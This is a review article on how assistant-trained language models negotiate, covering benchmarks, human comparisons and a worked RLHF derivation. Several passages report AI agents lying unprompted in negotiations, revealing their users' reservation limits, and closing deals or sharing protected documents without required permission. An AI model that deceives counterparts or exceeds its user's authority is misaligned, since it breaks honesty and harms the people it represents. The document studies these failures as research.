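# How Assertive Chat-Trained Language Models Are as Negotiators and Leaders

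## Base models, chat models and how firmness in bargaining is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to be helpful and agreeable. Companies now give such models work in which agreeableness might cost money. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about a large competition between AI negotiators. Researchers have also let models run small businesses and supervise other workers. Does training a model to be a helpful assistant make it a weak negotiator or manager, or will it be forceful when told to be?

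A chat model that bargains badly may have bargained just as badly before it was trained as an assistant, so its poor bargaining alone doesn't show that the training was the cause. "Forceful" can mean a harsh tone, stubbornness about an offer, a good price or a willingness to lie, and these turn out to be fairly independent of one another.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developer repeatedly adjusts it to get better at guessing the next word in an enormous amount of writing. The trained model continues whatever text it receives. Given the start of a haggling scene, it will produce a plausible next line, which may suit a pushover or a hard bargainer depending on what came before.

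All training after that stage is post-training, which turns the base model into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to produce similar answers. Preference optimization usually follows. People, or an AI model in their place, compare answers and pick the better one, and training then shifts the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. Two common methods are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which typically builds a separate model of the raters' preferences and uses its scores to train the language model, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on the compared pairs directly. Many developers add further training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code.

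In this literature, "base" can refer to a finished chat model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school negotiation exercises, compares "base agents" with "pro agents", but both are chat models. The pro agents have additional private prompts for tracking the talks and planning the next move. Because both are chat models, a comparison of this kind can show how well they bargain but not whether post-training is the reason.

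### One sale, in numbers

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for an item and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal, and that range is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 40, is the surplus, the total gain from a deal, which the two divide between them.

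The seller opens at 110 and the buyer at 50. After some back and forth they settle at 70. The seller's surplus share is

(70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 10/40 = 25%,

and the buyer gets the other 75%. A concession is a move from one's last offer toward the other side's position. The seller came down from 110 to 70, which is 40 units, while the buyer came up by 20. So the seller made 40 of the 60 units of movement, or 67%.

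The two opening offers were equally ambitious, each 30 away from 80, the middle of the bargaining zone. If the parties had conceded at the same rate, they would have met at 80 and split the surplus evenly. The seller lost ground entirely in the concessions, so comparing only the opening offers would have missed it.

A reservation price usually comes from what a party can do elsewhere. If a dealer has offered the seller 60, selling to that dealer is the seller's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If another dealer offers 75, the seller's floor rises to 75 and the zone shrinks to 75–100. The deal at 70 would then be a mistake rather than just a weak bargain, because the seller could get 75 elsewhere.

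### Tone, offers, payoff and deception

An assertive negotiator presses their own side's interest by making demanding offers, refusing proposals and holding positions. This requires neither rudeness nor lying. Studies of AI negotiators often conflate four measures: the tone of the messages, the pattern of offers and concessions, the payoff, and the amount of deception. The four imaginary sellers below will each accept no less than 60, and each faces a buyer who will pay no more than 100.

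| What the seller does | Tone | Offers | Price (surplus share) | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snaps "No small talk, your price?" and takes the buyer's first bid | Curt | No resistance at all | 62 (5%) | None |
| Thanks the buyer at every turn, opens at 110, stops at 90 | Warm | Firm | 90 (75%) | None |
| Asks 95 of a buyer in a hurry, who pays it | Neutral | Never put to the test | 95 (88%) | None |
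| Apologetically invents a rival bid of 85 | Warm | Middling | 85 (63%) | One |

Tone and firmness can also vary separately in real agents. The competition in the press release drew people from dozens of countries, who wrote instructions for AI negotiators that then bargained with one another. One entrant, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. MIT Sloan reports that it claimed value effectively. "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics, struggled to claim value because other agents kept walking away. These two cases were selected from a large field, but they are enough to show that an agent can bargain hard in a soft tone.

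Offers are easier to score than tone because they are numbers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) records how far an agent's opening offer is from the middle of the bargaining zone, whether its offers change in bursts or gradually, and its rigidity, the fraction of turns in which it repeats its last offer or refuses to concede. In the paper's house sale, the seller's floor is $225,000 and the buyer's ceiling is $235,000, so the middle is $230,000.

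Even within this one measure, one part can change while another hardly does. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026), two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over second-hand goods in English and in Korean. Buyers' opening offers hardly differed between the languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean, by about a third of the gap between the two sides' target prices.

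It is hard to measure whether holding firm improves an agent's payoff, because the payoff also depends on the opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, address this by using a program they wrote as the opponent. The program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance, and it follows set rules for accepting, countering and leaving. A language model only puts its moves into words. Thirteen AI agents and three mechanical rules that used no AI each played the same 1,800 negotiations against it.

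One of those rules, nearly the firmest possible for a bargainer that still concedes, gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. It captured 30% of the surplus in the deals it closed, while a rule that gave up 30% of the distance each time captured 39%. The simulated opponent reacts to how its counterpart concedes, so a different opponent might well reverse the order. Even so, the firmness of a bargainer's offers and the payoff it gets are separate measurements.

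Deception here means making a false statement, such as a buyer with a ceiling of 100 saying "I cannot go above 70." Opening at 50 or refusing to reveal the ceiling doesn't count. Zhu and colleagues had a language model judge count lies in the transcripts. In their price-haggling scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the most lies, about 0.50 per message, and took 42% of the surplus on average. GPT-5 told 0.29 per message and took 63%, the largest share of the 13 models. In the scenarios with several terms to settle, the side that lied more than its opponent tended to get a slightly larger share, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying, which leaves most of the variation in payoff unexplained.

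For a manager, the equivalents are how brusque or gentle they are, whether their refusals and decisions stick, how the business performs, and how honest they are with staff and customers. Deference belongs with the second. It means changing one's judgment because of who the other party is or because they pressed, rather than because they gave a good reason.

### Why closing every deal can be a bad sign

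Many studies report the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A high deal rate does not necessarily mean that an agent negotiates well. If walking away counts as zero, the average payoff is the deal rate multiplied by the average gain per deal. An agent can raise its deal rate to 100% by accepting any offer, but this lowers its average gain per deal.

The deal rate does not distinguish a strong bargainer from a simple mechanical rule when both close almost every possible deal. Among the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible and took 52% of the surplus in them, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 70%. The mechanical rule that gave up 30% of the distance with every offer also closed 99.9%.

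The English-language runs by Eom and Khandwekar show a starker trade-off between closing deals and getting a low price. When the seller had no urgent need for cash, buyers who were told to concede readily closed all 36 deals, at an average price 94% of the way from their own target to the seller's. Buyers without those instructions closed only 4 of 36, at an average of 27% of the way. The total savings relative to the seller's target were slightly larger for those 4 deals than for the 36.

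That calculation is crude. Four deals are very few, and the percentages are not shares of the surplus, since a target is the price a party hopes for, not its reservation price. A low deal rate can also reflect poor bargaining. In 28 of the 32 failed negotiations, the buyer left after treating its target as a hard limit, and some of those buyers may have given up deals worth having. Still, the comparison shows that always reaching agreement does not by itself make the first group the better negotiators.

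Models may also settle for an early offer without exploring the alternatives. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI assistants choose between businesses on a customer's behalf, leaned heavily toward the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 100% of the time in some conditions. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports similar behavior in an AI seller without special negotiation training. Three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, and the seller focused on the highest bidder. It never explored whether the other two would pay more, although one of them had a budget of $40.11, against $25.40 for the buyer it chose. The paper describes an "agreeableness" bias in standard models, a preference for closing any deal over getting a good one.

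The deal rate misleads most when no acceptable deal exists. Zhu and colleagues gave 232 chat models a property negotiation in which every possible contract broke one side's absolute requirements. Each model played both sides, six times. Of these models, 149 walked away every time. The other 83 agreed at least once, and the deal rate counts those errors as successes. Recent leading models rarely make this error. In the no-deal rounds that Zhang and colleagues ran, 12 of the 13 agents never agreed, and the other agreed in 0.17% of cases.

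### When conceding is right

A concession is not always a weakness. In the earlier example of the sale at 70, the seller came down 40 units and kept a quarter of the surplus, but whether that was poor bargaining cannot be judged from the price alone.

Suppose the buyer had a strong alternative, the same item from another shop at 72. The buyer's true ceiling is then 72, so the surplus is only 12, and a seller who gets 70 has taken 10 of it, or 83%. The offers and concessions are the same as in the first version, but here the concessions show good judgment, because holding out for 80 would have lost the sale.

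Or suppose the parties are settling a delivery date as well as a price. Late delivery is worth 15 to the seller and costs the buyer only 5. If the buyer accepts late delivery and the seller accepts a price of 70 instead of 80, the total surplus grows from 40 to 50, and each side gets 25 instead of 20. Negotiation scholars call this log-rolling, the exchange of concessions across issues that the two sides value differently. An agent that refused to concede on any issue would miss these gains.

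Future dealings matter too, because a counterpart who resents one bargain may not come back for another. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies of people, found that ambitious opening offers improved the value of the agreement by 1.14 standard deviations compared with moderate ones, a large effect. They also led to fewer deals and left the other side feeling worse about the negotiation, with both effects about 0.4 standard deviations in size. All three effects were smaller when more issues were being negotiated.

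AI agents show a similar trade-off. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an early account of the competition that produced "Therapist 2.0", rated each entrant's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in negotiations with several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. Every agent ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Agents met their opponents in separate encounters, so the competition could not measure how a reputation for warmth or toughness would affect results over time.

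Studies of human bargaining don't support giving way in general either. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, pooled 34 studies of bargaining over a fixed surplus and found that hard bargaining earned more money, while soft bargaining left better feelings. Soft bargaining did not earn more even when an impasse was likely and costly, contrary to their prediction. Soft bargainers earned the most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions, unlike the seller who gave up 40 units in return for 20.

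## How chat models bargain when told only their goal

A chat model that is given a role, a payoff and a walk-away point but no advice on style has to choose its own way of bargaining. Two comparisons with people give very different impressions of how chat models do this. In one, chat models from 2024 asked for little and gave away chips they could have kept. In the other, GPT-5 negotiated against business students at the end of a negotiation course and won about 60% of the money at stake.

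### A trading game without conversation

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people, chat models and a purpose-built program play the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color, and versions of the game have two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other color, the computer assigns each player a private value, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, each blue chip the first trades to the second creates 70 cents of gain. The number of green chips the second player gives in return determines how the two split that gain.

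Players take turns proposing trades, with three turns each. The proposer chooses a color to give, a color to get and a quantity of each. The other two players accept or decline without knowing each other's answer, and if both accept, the computer picks one at random. Players can't send messages, so the result reflects how much each player asks for and not their tone.

The 216 human players signed up online, played two games each in groups of three, and received their gain from one of the games in cash. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same 144 games with groups made up only of GPT-4o, only of Gemini 1.5 Pro, or only of the program. Both chat models date from May 2024, so the results describe an early generation. The models' prompt, which stayed close to the human instructions, told them to make as much money as possible and to propose only trades that gained them something. The program,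 a "Bayesian agent", tracks which private values its opponents could still hold, given the trades they have accepted and refused, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

These are the results for the three-color version. The last two columns cover only the proposals that another player accepted.

| Players | Group's gain, as a share of the maximum | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
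|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

Other players usually accepted the chat models' proposals and often refused the program's. People asked for more than the chat models did, kept their proposals close to one chip for one, and had more of them refused.

The group's total gain did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and people in any version of the game, but that total is a poor measure of how well a player protects its own interests. A trade that moves blue chips to someone who values them more raises the total whatever the price. Overpaying in green chips, which everyone values equally, doesn't change the total, because another copy of GPT-4o gains what the first one loses. Qian and colleagues never put people and GPT-4o in the same group, so it is only an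 inference that GPT-4o would have lost those chips to people. But people gained nearly three times as much as GPT-4o from each accepted proposal.

Players that traded too readily also missed later gains. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of its ten red chips, then lacked the red chips for a $2.00 trade on the next turn. GPT-4o often ran short of chips this way because it committed them early.

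Qian and colleagues suggest that the chat models demanded so little because they were trained on cooperative dialogue, were cautious without feedback, and had learned to avoid lopsided outcomes. They also say that the cause is unclear, and they did not test a base model.

Some of the generosity looks like bad arithmetic. In the two-color version, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals, although its prompt ruled out trades at a loss. People could see on screen how a proposal would change the value of their chips before they sent it, but the models had to calculate this themselves. A player that miscalculates will sometimes ask for too much and sometimes for too little. The others will refuse when it asks for too much and accept when it asks for too little, so its completed trades will look generous even if it didn't intend to give anything away.

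Miscounting can't be the whole explanation, because even GPT-4o's rejected proposals were modest. In the three-color game, they would have gained it 35 cents on average, compared with $1.83 for people's rejected proposals. This timidity could still come from cautious predictions of what others will accept rather than from generosity.

Two smaller models from a later generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were timid in another way. About nine in ten of their offers swapped one chip for one chip. They rarely proposed trades that would gain them more than $2 or leave them with a loss. Both had also been through assistant training, so such training doesn't always lead a model to give away 1.8 chips for one.

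### GPT-5 against trained students

Zhu and colleagues' sessions with people are a harder test because the two sides talk and the people were trained in negotiation. The participants were students at an American business school who had just finished a semester of negotiation. They bargained against the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in a chat window for up to six rounds.

In one exercise, the student sold a small property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. Their reservation prices were $200,000 apart, and each side's score was its share of that surplus. The second exercise was a job offer with seven terms, including salary, start date and location. The two sides could increase the surplus by log-rolling, which means conceding on terms they cared less about in return for gains on terms they cared more about. Each side's score was its share of the surplus they created.

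| Exercise | GPT-5's instructions | Sessions | Students' share | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property price | Role and payoff only | 34 | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| Property price | Plus planning prompts | 34 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| Job offer | Plus planning prompts | 40 | 53.8% | 46.2% |

The first row shows GPT-5's default. With no advice on style, it gained about $116,000 on average and the student about $84,000, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.019). Adding the planning prompts, which are instructions to open ambitiously and resist offers worse than earlier ones, raised GPT-5's share by about four percentage points, but that increase could easily be noise. Across both setups, GPT-5 took 60.3%.

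The job-offer result is close to a tie. The students' 53.8% has a margin of error from 44.5% to 62.9%, and the sample was large enough to detect only a medium or large difference. The students had also just taken a lesson on trading across several terms. GPT-5 always had the planning prompts in this exercise, so the result doesn't show how the model handles several terms without them.

Even the property result calls for some caution. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so any built-in advantage to the buyer would count as its skill. The $200 lottery for students rewarded completing a deal at any price, which gave them a small push toward settling. But they also had reason to bargain well, because they knew they would get individual feedback and had to write an analysis of their own performance for the course. The comparison also leaves out the 7 of 89 sessions that ended without a deal.

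Bluffing may account for part of GPT-5's advantage. Models in this benchmark lie without being told to, often by inventing a fact such as a boss's refusal, and most of them lie more when price is the only topic. One of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o4-mini, told 6 lies per 100 messages when negotiating several terms and 47 per 100 when negotiating only price. When only price is at stake, most arguments rest on claims that the other side can't check.

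In the property exercise, GPT-5 took more than half the surplus from students who had studied negotiation for a semester, even though it had been through full assistant training and nobody had told it to be tough. Chat models are therefore not all pushovers. But a comparison with students can't show whether the training made GPT-5 softer than it would otherwise have been.

GPT-5 was the strongest haggler of the 13 models in the benchmark, so it doesn't represent chat models in general either. Most of the 13 had also passed the test with the impossible property deal, so they were already a disciplined group. Even so, a few occasionally signed deals worse than walking away. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so most often, but it still kept to its limit 95% of the time.

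In a separate job-offer exercise, Zhu and colleagues paired students with students and each model with a copy of itself, and measured how much of the largest possible joint surplus each pair found. Student pairs found 87%, GPT-5 pairs 96%, Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 75%. The model pairs missed trades that would have helped both copies. Neither copy exploited the other, since both were the same model. This failure is easy to confuse with softness, because pairs could miss such trades either by agreeing too quickly or by searching badly. The planning prompts raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 90%, while prompts that only recorded offers and preferences did little for it when used alone. Its shortfall therefore seems to have come more from the lack of a plan than from reluctance to ask for more.

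### Measured against ideal play

People are an uncertain standard for comparison because they make mistakes too. Another standard is the Nash equilibrium from game theory, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, in a sealed-bid auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. Each bidder knows only their own value for the item, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. A bidder with a value of 80 bids 40, wins four times in five and gains 32 on average. If that bidder offers 70 instead, they win every time but gain only 10. Over-conceding, in this sense, means giving up more to raise the chance of agreement than the higher chance is worth.

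*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares language models with such equilibria in auctions, markets and public-goods games, and also tests them against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, yielded to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. These results are consistent with soft bargaining, but we can't infer a model's motive from how far it departs from equilibrium. In a standard public-goods game, the selfish equilibrium is to contribute nothing, yet people regularly contribute something. In an auction, a bidder may bid too high only because it couldn't work out the right bid.

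A better way to separate the two explanations is to give an agent the information it lacks and see whether it still concedes. Zhang and colleagues could do this because their opponent was a program they understood completely. They computed the best possible play against it and compared each model's overall surplus with that ideal, counting a missed deal as zero. The models were given a limit they must not cross but were not told what style to use. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% of the ideal, GPT-5.5 67% and GPT-4o-mini 22%. The crude rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance each time reached 43%.

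Several models then replayed the negotiations under two further conditions. In one, they received the correct odds on the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and stance, updated every round. In the other, they were told the true values.

GPT-4o-mini hardly improved under either condition, and 98% of its gap remained after it was given full information about its opponent. This small model from 2024 also closed only 52% of the possible deals. An over-eager agent would have closed more, so weak reasoning explains these results better than agreeableness does.

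Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, gained almost nothing from being told the correct odds, but being told the true values closed its gap completely. A fixed urge to please doesn't easily explain this, because the model should then have kept conceding even when it knew exactly how far it could push. It seems more likely that the model handles uncertainty badly and concedes to avoid losing the deal. The result doesn't rule out an urge to please, though, since knowing the other side's limit also removes the social risk of pressing for it.

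One result from the same experiments does look social. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the opponent's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when the wording gave nothing away, even though the clues should have helped. The drop ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. A model that had only failed to read the clues would have done equally well either way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressuring messages made their play brittle. Most models captured the least against the hardball opponent.

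That effect is small compared with the differences between models. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, the best and worst models were 17 points apart, and their styles differed as much as their results. Some opened high and held, some opened high and then gave way, and others accepted early. Each model kept its style when the opponent changed. Models that opened firmly didn't always respect their own limits. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, opened strongly but sometimes offered prices beyond its limit when no deal was possible, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. All of these models had assistant training, so that training evidently doesn't lead to one way of bargaining.

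### The pull of the opening price

Suppose a car seller asks $45,000 and always meets the buyer halfway. A buyer who opens at $25,000 pays $35,000, and one who opens at $15,000 pays $30,000. The seller's reservation price doesn't affect either result. This is the simplest form of dependence on an anchor, and a buyer who notices it can exploit it by opening lower.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in simulated car sales. A buyer and a seller, both played by the open-weight model Qwen3-235B from 2025, negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior, and reached agreement on them. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered to it, and these changed at random between negotiations. In the 123 sedan sales, the final price followed the first price either side named and was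 only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price.

The models chose their own opening prices, so this is a correlation, not a controlled test of different openings. Price also made up only 17% of what mattered to the buyer on average, so carelessness about it did the buyer fairly little harm. People have the same weakness, since ambitious first offers have a large effect in human bargaining too.

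A model that starts from the last number in the conversation and adjusts it a little will end up near that anchor, so agreeableness isn't needed to explain any of this. Anchors can also help an agent that is able to use them well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their abstract goods with Amazon products and showed the agents a reference price, the stronger models tended to capture more of the surplus and the weaker ones less. The opponent's wording also did less harm to all 11 models tested, presumably because they had more solid information to rely on than the opponent's messages.

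When Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models, the side that opened the conversation about a contractor's price ended with a slightly smaller share. An opening helps the side that makes it only if it is ambitious, and a modest one anchors the talks in the other side's favor.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants the luxury interior should demand something in return for it. To test whether a model would do this, Cosentino and colleagues gave one side, both sides or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations under each condition and scored the results from 0, which is as good as walking away, to 1, which is the best possible contract for a party.

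With no lists, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's average rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40. The buyer's gain is roughly three standard errors and probably isn't chance, though the seller's loss could be. So the seller's list mainly helped the buyer it described. Having a list barely helped buyers either, raising their average from 0.65 to 0.67.

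The sellers had understood the lists. In the reasoning that Qwen3 writes out before it answers, informed agents named the other side's main priorities, and the direction of each, with about 70% accuracy or better from around the middle of the talks. But when a seller moved toward something the buyer wanted in its offers, it usually got nothing of value in return. Where the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior ended up with about the same price as sellers who hadn't, within $1,000.

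The seller gave the customer what it learned they wanted, but buyers tended to move their offers away from what they believed the seller wanted, even though both were the same model with the same training. A general wish to please should have softened both, so it doesn't easily explain the seller's behavior, even though this looks like the clearest case of agreeableness so far. Negotiations also failed more often when only the seller had a list (22% against 13%), which shouldn't have happened if the seller's only aim was to satisfy the buyer. The model may instead have been imitating an obliging salesperson and a demanding customer, roles it could have learned from ordinary text without any assistant training.

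Cosentino and colleagues reminded both agents to ask for something in return by making them state, before every offer, one thing they would give, one thing they wanted for it, and the exact exchange. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. The agents could propose a sensible exchange and then drop it a turn later, or propose one that conflicted with the other side's. This suggests that they planned poorly over several turns, rather than that they lacked the idea of asking for something in return. The planning prompts of Zhu and colleagues did help several models find joint gains. They also kept a running record of the talks and revised the plan each round, which may explain the better results, although the models and tasks also differed.

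### Lowball offers and stonewalling

Most of these agents bargained for themselves, but *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that act for someone else, for example by seeking a refund, disputing a medical bill or selling a bicycle. The opponent is a program that opens with a poor offer and accepts anything within its true maximum. Each time the agent refuses or counters, the program closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and that maximum. An agent succeeds if it gets an acceptable deal, or walks away when there is none, without breaking the user's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing something it should keep private.

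Liu tested 17 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,435 scenarios each. All were small or medium-sized, with at most 120 billion parameters, and ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set low. The results therefore show how quick, fairly cheap agents behave and can't be generalized to the leading models.

Every situation came in several versions, one of them with a cooperative opponent. The lowball opponent made a worse opening offer and conceded more slowly. The stonewalling opponent called its first position final. If it was a company, it falsely claimed that no one higher up could review the case, and it ignored the agent's evidence until the agent asked for a review anyway. If the opponent was a private person, they were bluffing and gave way after two firm refusals.

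Average success was 38% against the cooperative opponent, 30% against the lowball opponent and 29% against the stonewaller. Of the 17 models, 16 did worse against lowballing and 12 did worse against stonewalling. When a company stonewalled, the agents asked for a higher review in only 56% of cases, although that remedy was always available.

Deference could explain that failure, since an agent that believes "this is final" won't look further, but two other versions of the same scenarios make this explanation less convincing. In one, the opponent claimed that its offer was about to expire. In the other, it invented a law or company policy that capped what it could pay. Its actual offers in both versions followed the same schedule as the cooperative opponent's, and success was practically unchanged, at 37% and 38%. A model prone to giving way under pressure should have given way here too. These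 agents did worse when the offers themselves changed, or when an obstacle took some initiative to get around. That suggests weak bargaining more than submissiveness, at least for models running without much reasoning.

Refusing to concede would not have helped the models. A simple program that never conceded succeeded in only 13% of the scenarios, mostly those where walking away was the right choice, because its opponent walked out 97% of the time. Another program succeeded in 92% by sharing useful evidence, not revealing its limit, and asking for a review when it received a "final" offer. Liu wrote that program knowing something about how the scenarios were built, so 92% is more an upper limit than a fair target.

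The agents hurt their users most by telling opponents the users' limits. Sixteen of the 17 models stated the limit more often than they accepted a deal below it. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B accepted a deal below the limit in 3% of episodes but stated the limit in 80%. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most successful model, stated it in only 2%. In one of those episodes, an internet provider had offered a credit of $140. Gemma asked for $165, then warned in the same message that its client would file a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. The message was forceful, but it revealed the client's limit, and the company paid $145.

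Liu measured the effect of such a sentence by inserting one, which stated the model's limit, into the opening messages of two small models. When the runs with and without the sentence both ended in a deal, and the model hadn't revealed its limit by itself, the sentence lowered the model's share of the available surplus by about 30 percentage points. That is close to the worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploits the information fully, which current AI opponents often fail to do.

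The agents mostly volunteered their limit. When the opponent tried to draw out private information, sometimes by asking about the limit directly, the agents revealed it only about one percentage point more often than with the cooperative opponent. An agent that gives in to pressure would show a larger difference. The habit looks more like an assistant's ordinary tendency to explain its position fully, in a setting where doing so is a mistake. Of the failures described here, this one has the most plausible link to assistant training, though poor judgment about how the other side can use the number would also produce it.

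### Pleasing the user or the opponent

Assistant training rewards a model for satisfying the person it works for. In a negotiation that person is usually the user, and satisfying the opponent may cost the user money. An agent eager to please the user could bargain harder or rush to bring back any deal, while one eager to please the opponent would mostly make concessions. An agent that reveals its user's limit helps the opponent, even if it doesn't intend to.

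The agents that Liu tested could use a turn to ask their user a private question at any point. But in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model, they closed a deal that needed the user's permission, or shared a protected document, without asking. They also sometimes forgot instructions, which is a different fault from trying too hard to satisfy the user. In some scenarios the user tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the deals that followed met only the old limit.

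These figures don't show whether an agent bargains differently when its user is present, because the agent could reach its user in every episode. Testing this would require comparing negotiations with and without the user following the conversation, while keeping the opponent and payoffs the same. The chip game shows that a model can be undemanding even with no user to serve. GPT-4o was trading for itself and had been told to make as much money as possible, but it still asked for about a third of what people did.

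## Why assistant training might soften a bargainer, and a test on 120 model pairs

GPT-4o may have asked for so little in the chip game because of its training as an assistant. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, argue that a model trained to be agreeable has an incentive to concede early or accept the other side's framing, whether or not that benefits it. They call this a plausible hypothesis and say that their own experiments don't test it.

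The hypothesis is that people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones, the reward model learns that preference, and optimization then makes agreeable answers more likely. If this also holds for bargaining, a chat model should concede more often than its base model. One study compares how well the models in 120 such pairs predict people's real bargaining decisions, but it doesn't test how the models themselves bargain.

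### From ratings to probabilities

The usual way to turn raters' choices between answers into a numerical reward, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If raters choose a polite counteroffer over a flat refusal 73% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the counteroffer about 1 point higher.

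Optimization then changes the language model so that it earns more reward, with a penalty for straying far from where it started. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Training looks for the policy π, meaning the probabilities of the model's possible responses, that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so reward − β × log(π/π₀) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

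π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, which in a negotiation includes everything both sides have said so far, and y is one possible response. π₀(y | x) is the probability of that response before training, π(y | x) is its probability afterward, and r(x, y) is its reward. β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained policy is therefore proportional to the base policy times exp(reward/β), and DPO aims at the same solution.

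### An invented lowball offer

Suppose a base model accepts a lowball offer 20% of the time, counters 50% of the time and refuses outright 30% of the time. Raters like accepting and countering equally (reward 1) and dislike refusing (reward 0), and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weights of accepting and countering by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and leaves the weight of refusing unchanged. The numbers in this example are invented.

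| Response | Before training | Reward | New weight | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20% | 1 | 1.478 | 27% |
| Counter | 50% | 1 | 3.695 | 67.5% |
| Refuse | 30% | 0 | 0.300 | 5.5% |

The model now accepts more often and almost never refuses, although nobody rated it on the price it got. It still refuses occasionally because never refusing would lower its average reward after the penalty from 0.85 to 0.82. The average reward before the penalty would rise from 0.945 to 1, but the penalty would grow by more.

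Whether the formula produces a softer bargainer depends on what raters reward. If raters thought a counteroffer half as good as accepting (rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0), the model would accept 47% of the time. If they regarded accepting a lowball offer as bad service and rewarded the other two responses instead, it would accept 3% of the time and refuse 36%, so the same training would make it a tougher bargainer than the base model.

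*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the shift almost disappears when the starting model already puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response. If the base model in the example had refused 99% of the time, it would still refuse 93% of the time after the same training.

Real training only approximates the formula. Also, π₀ is usually the fine-tuned model, not the raw base model, so the formula leaves out anything the model learned from the example answers.

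### Do raters reward agreement?

The evidence for the first claim comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study in which Sharma and colleagues examined human preference judgments that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

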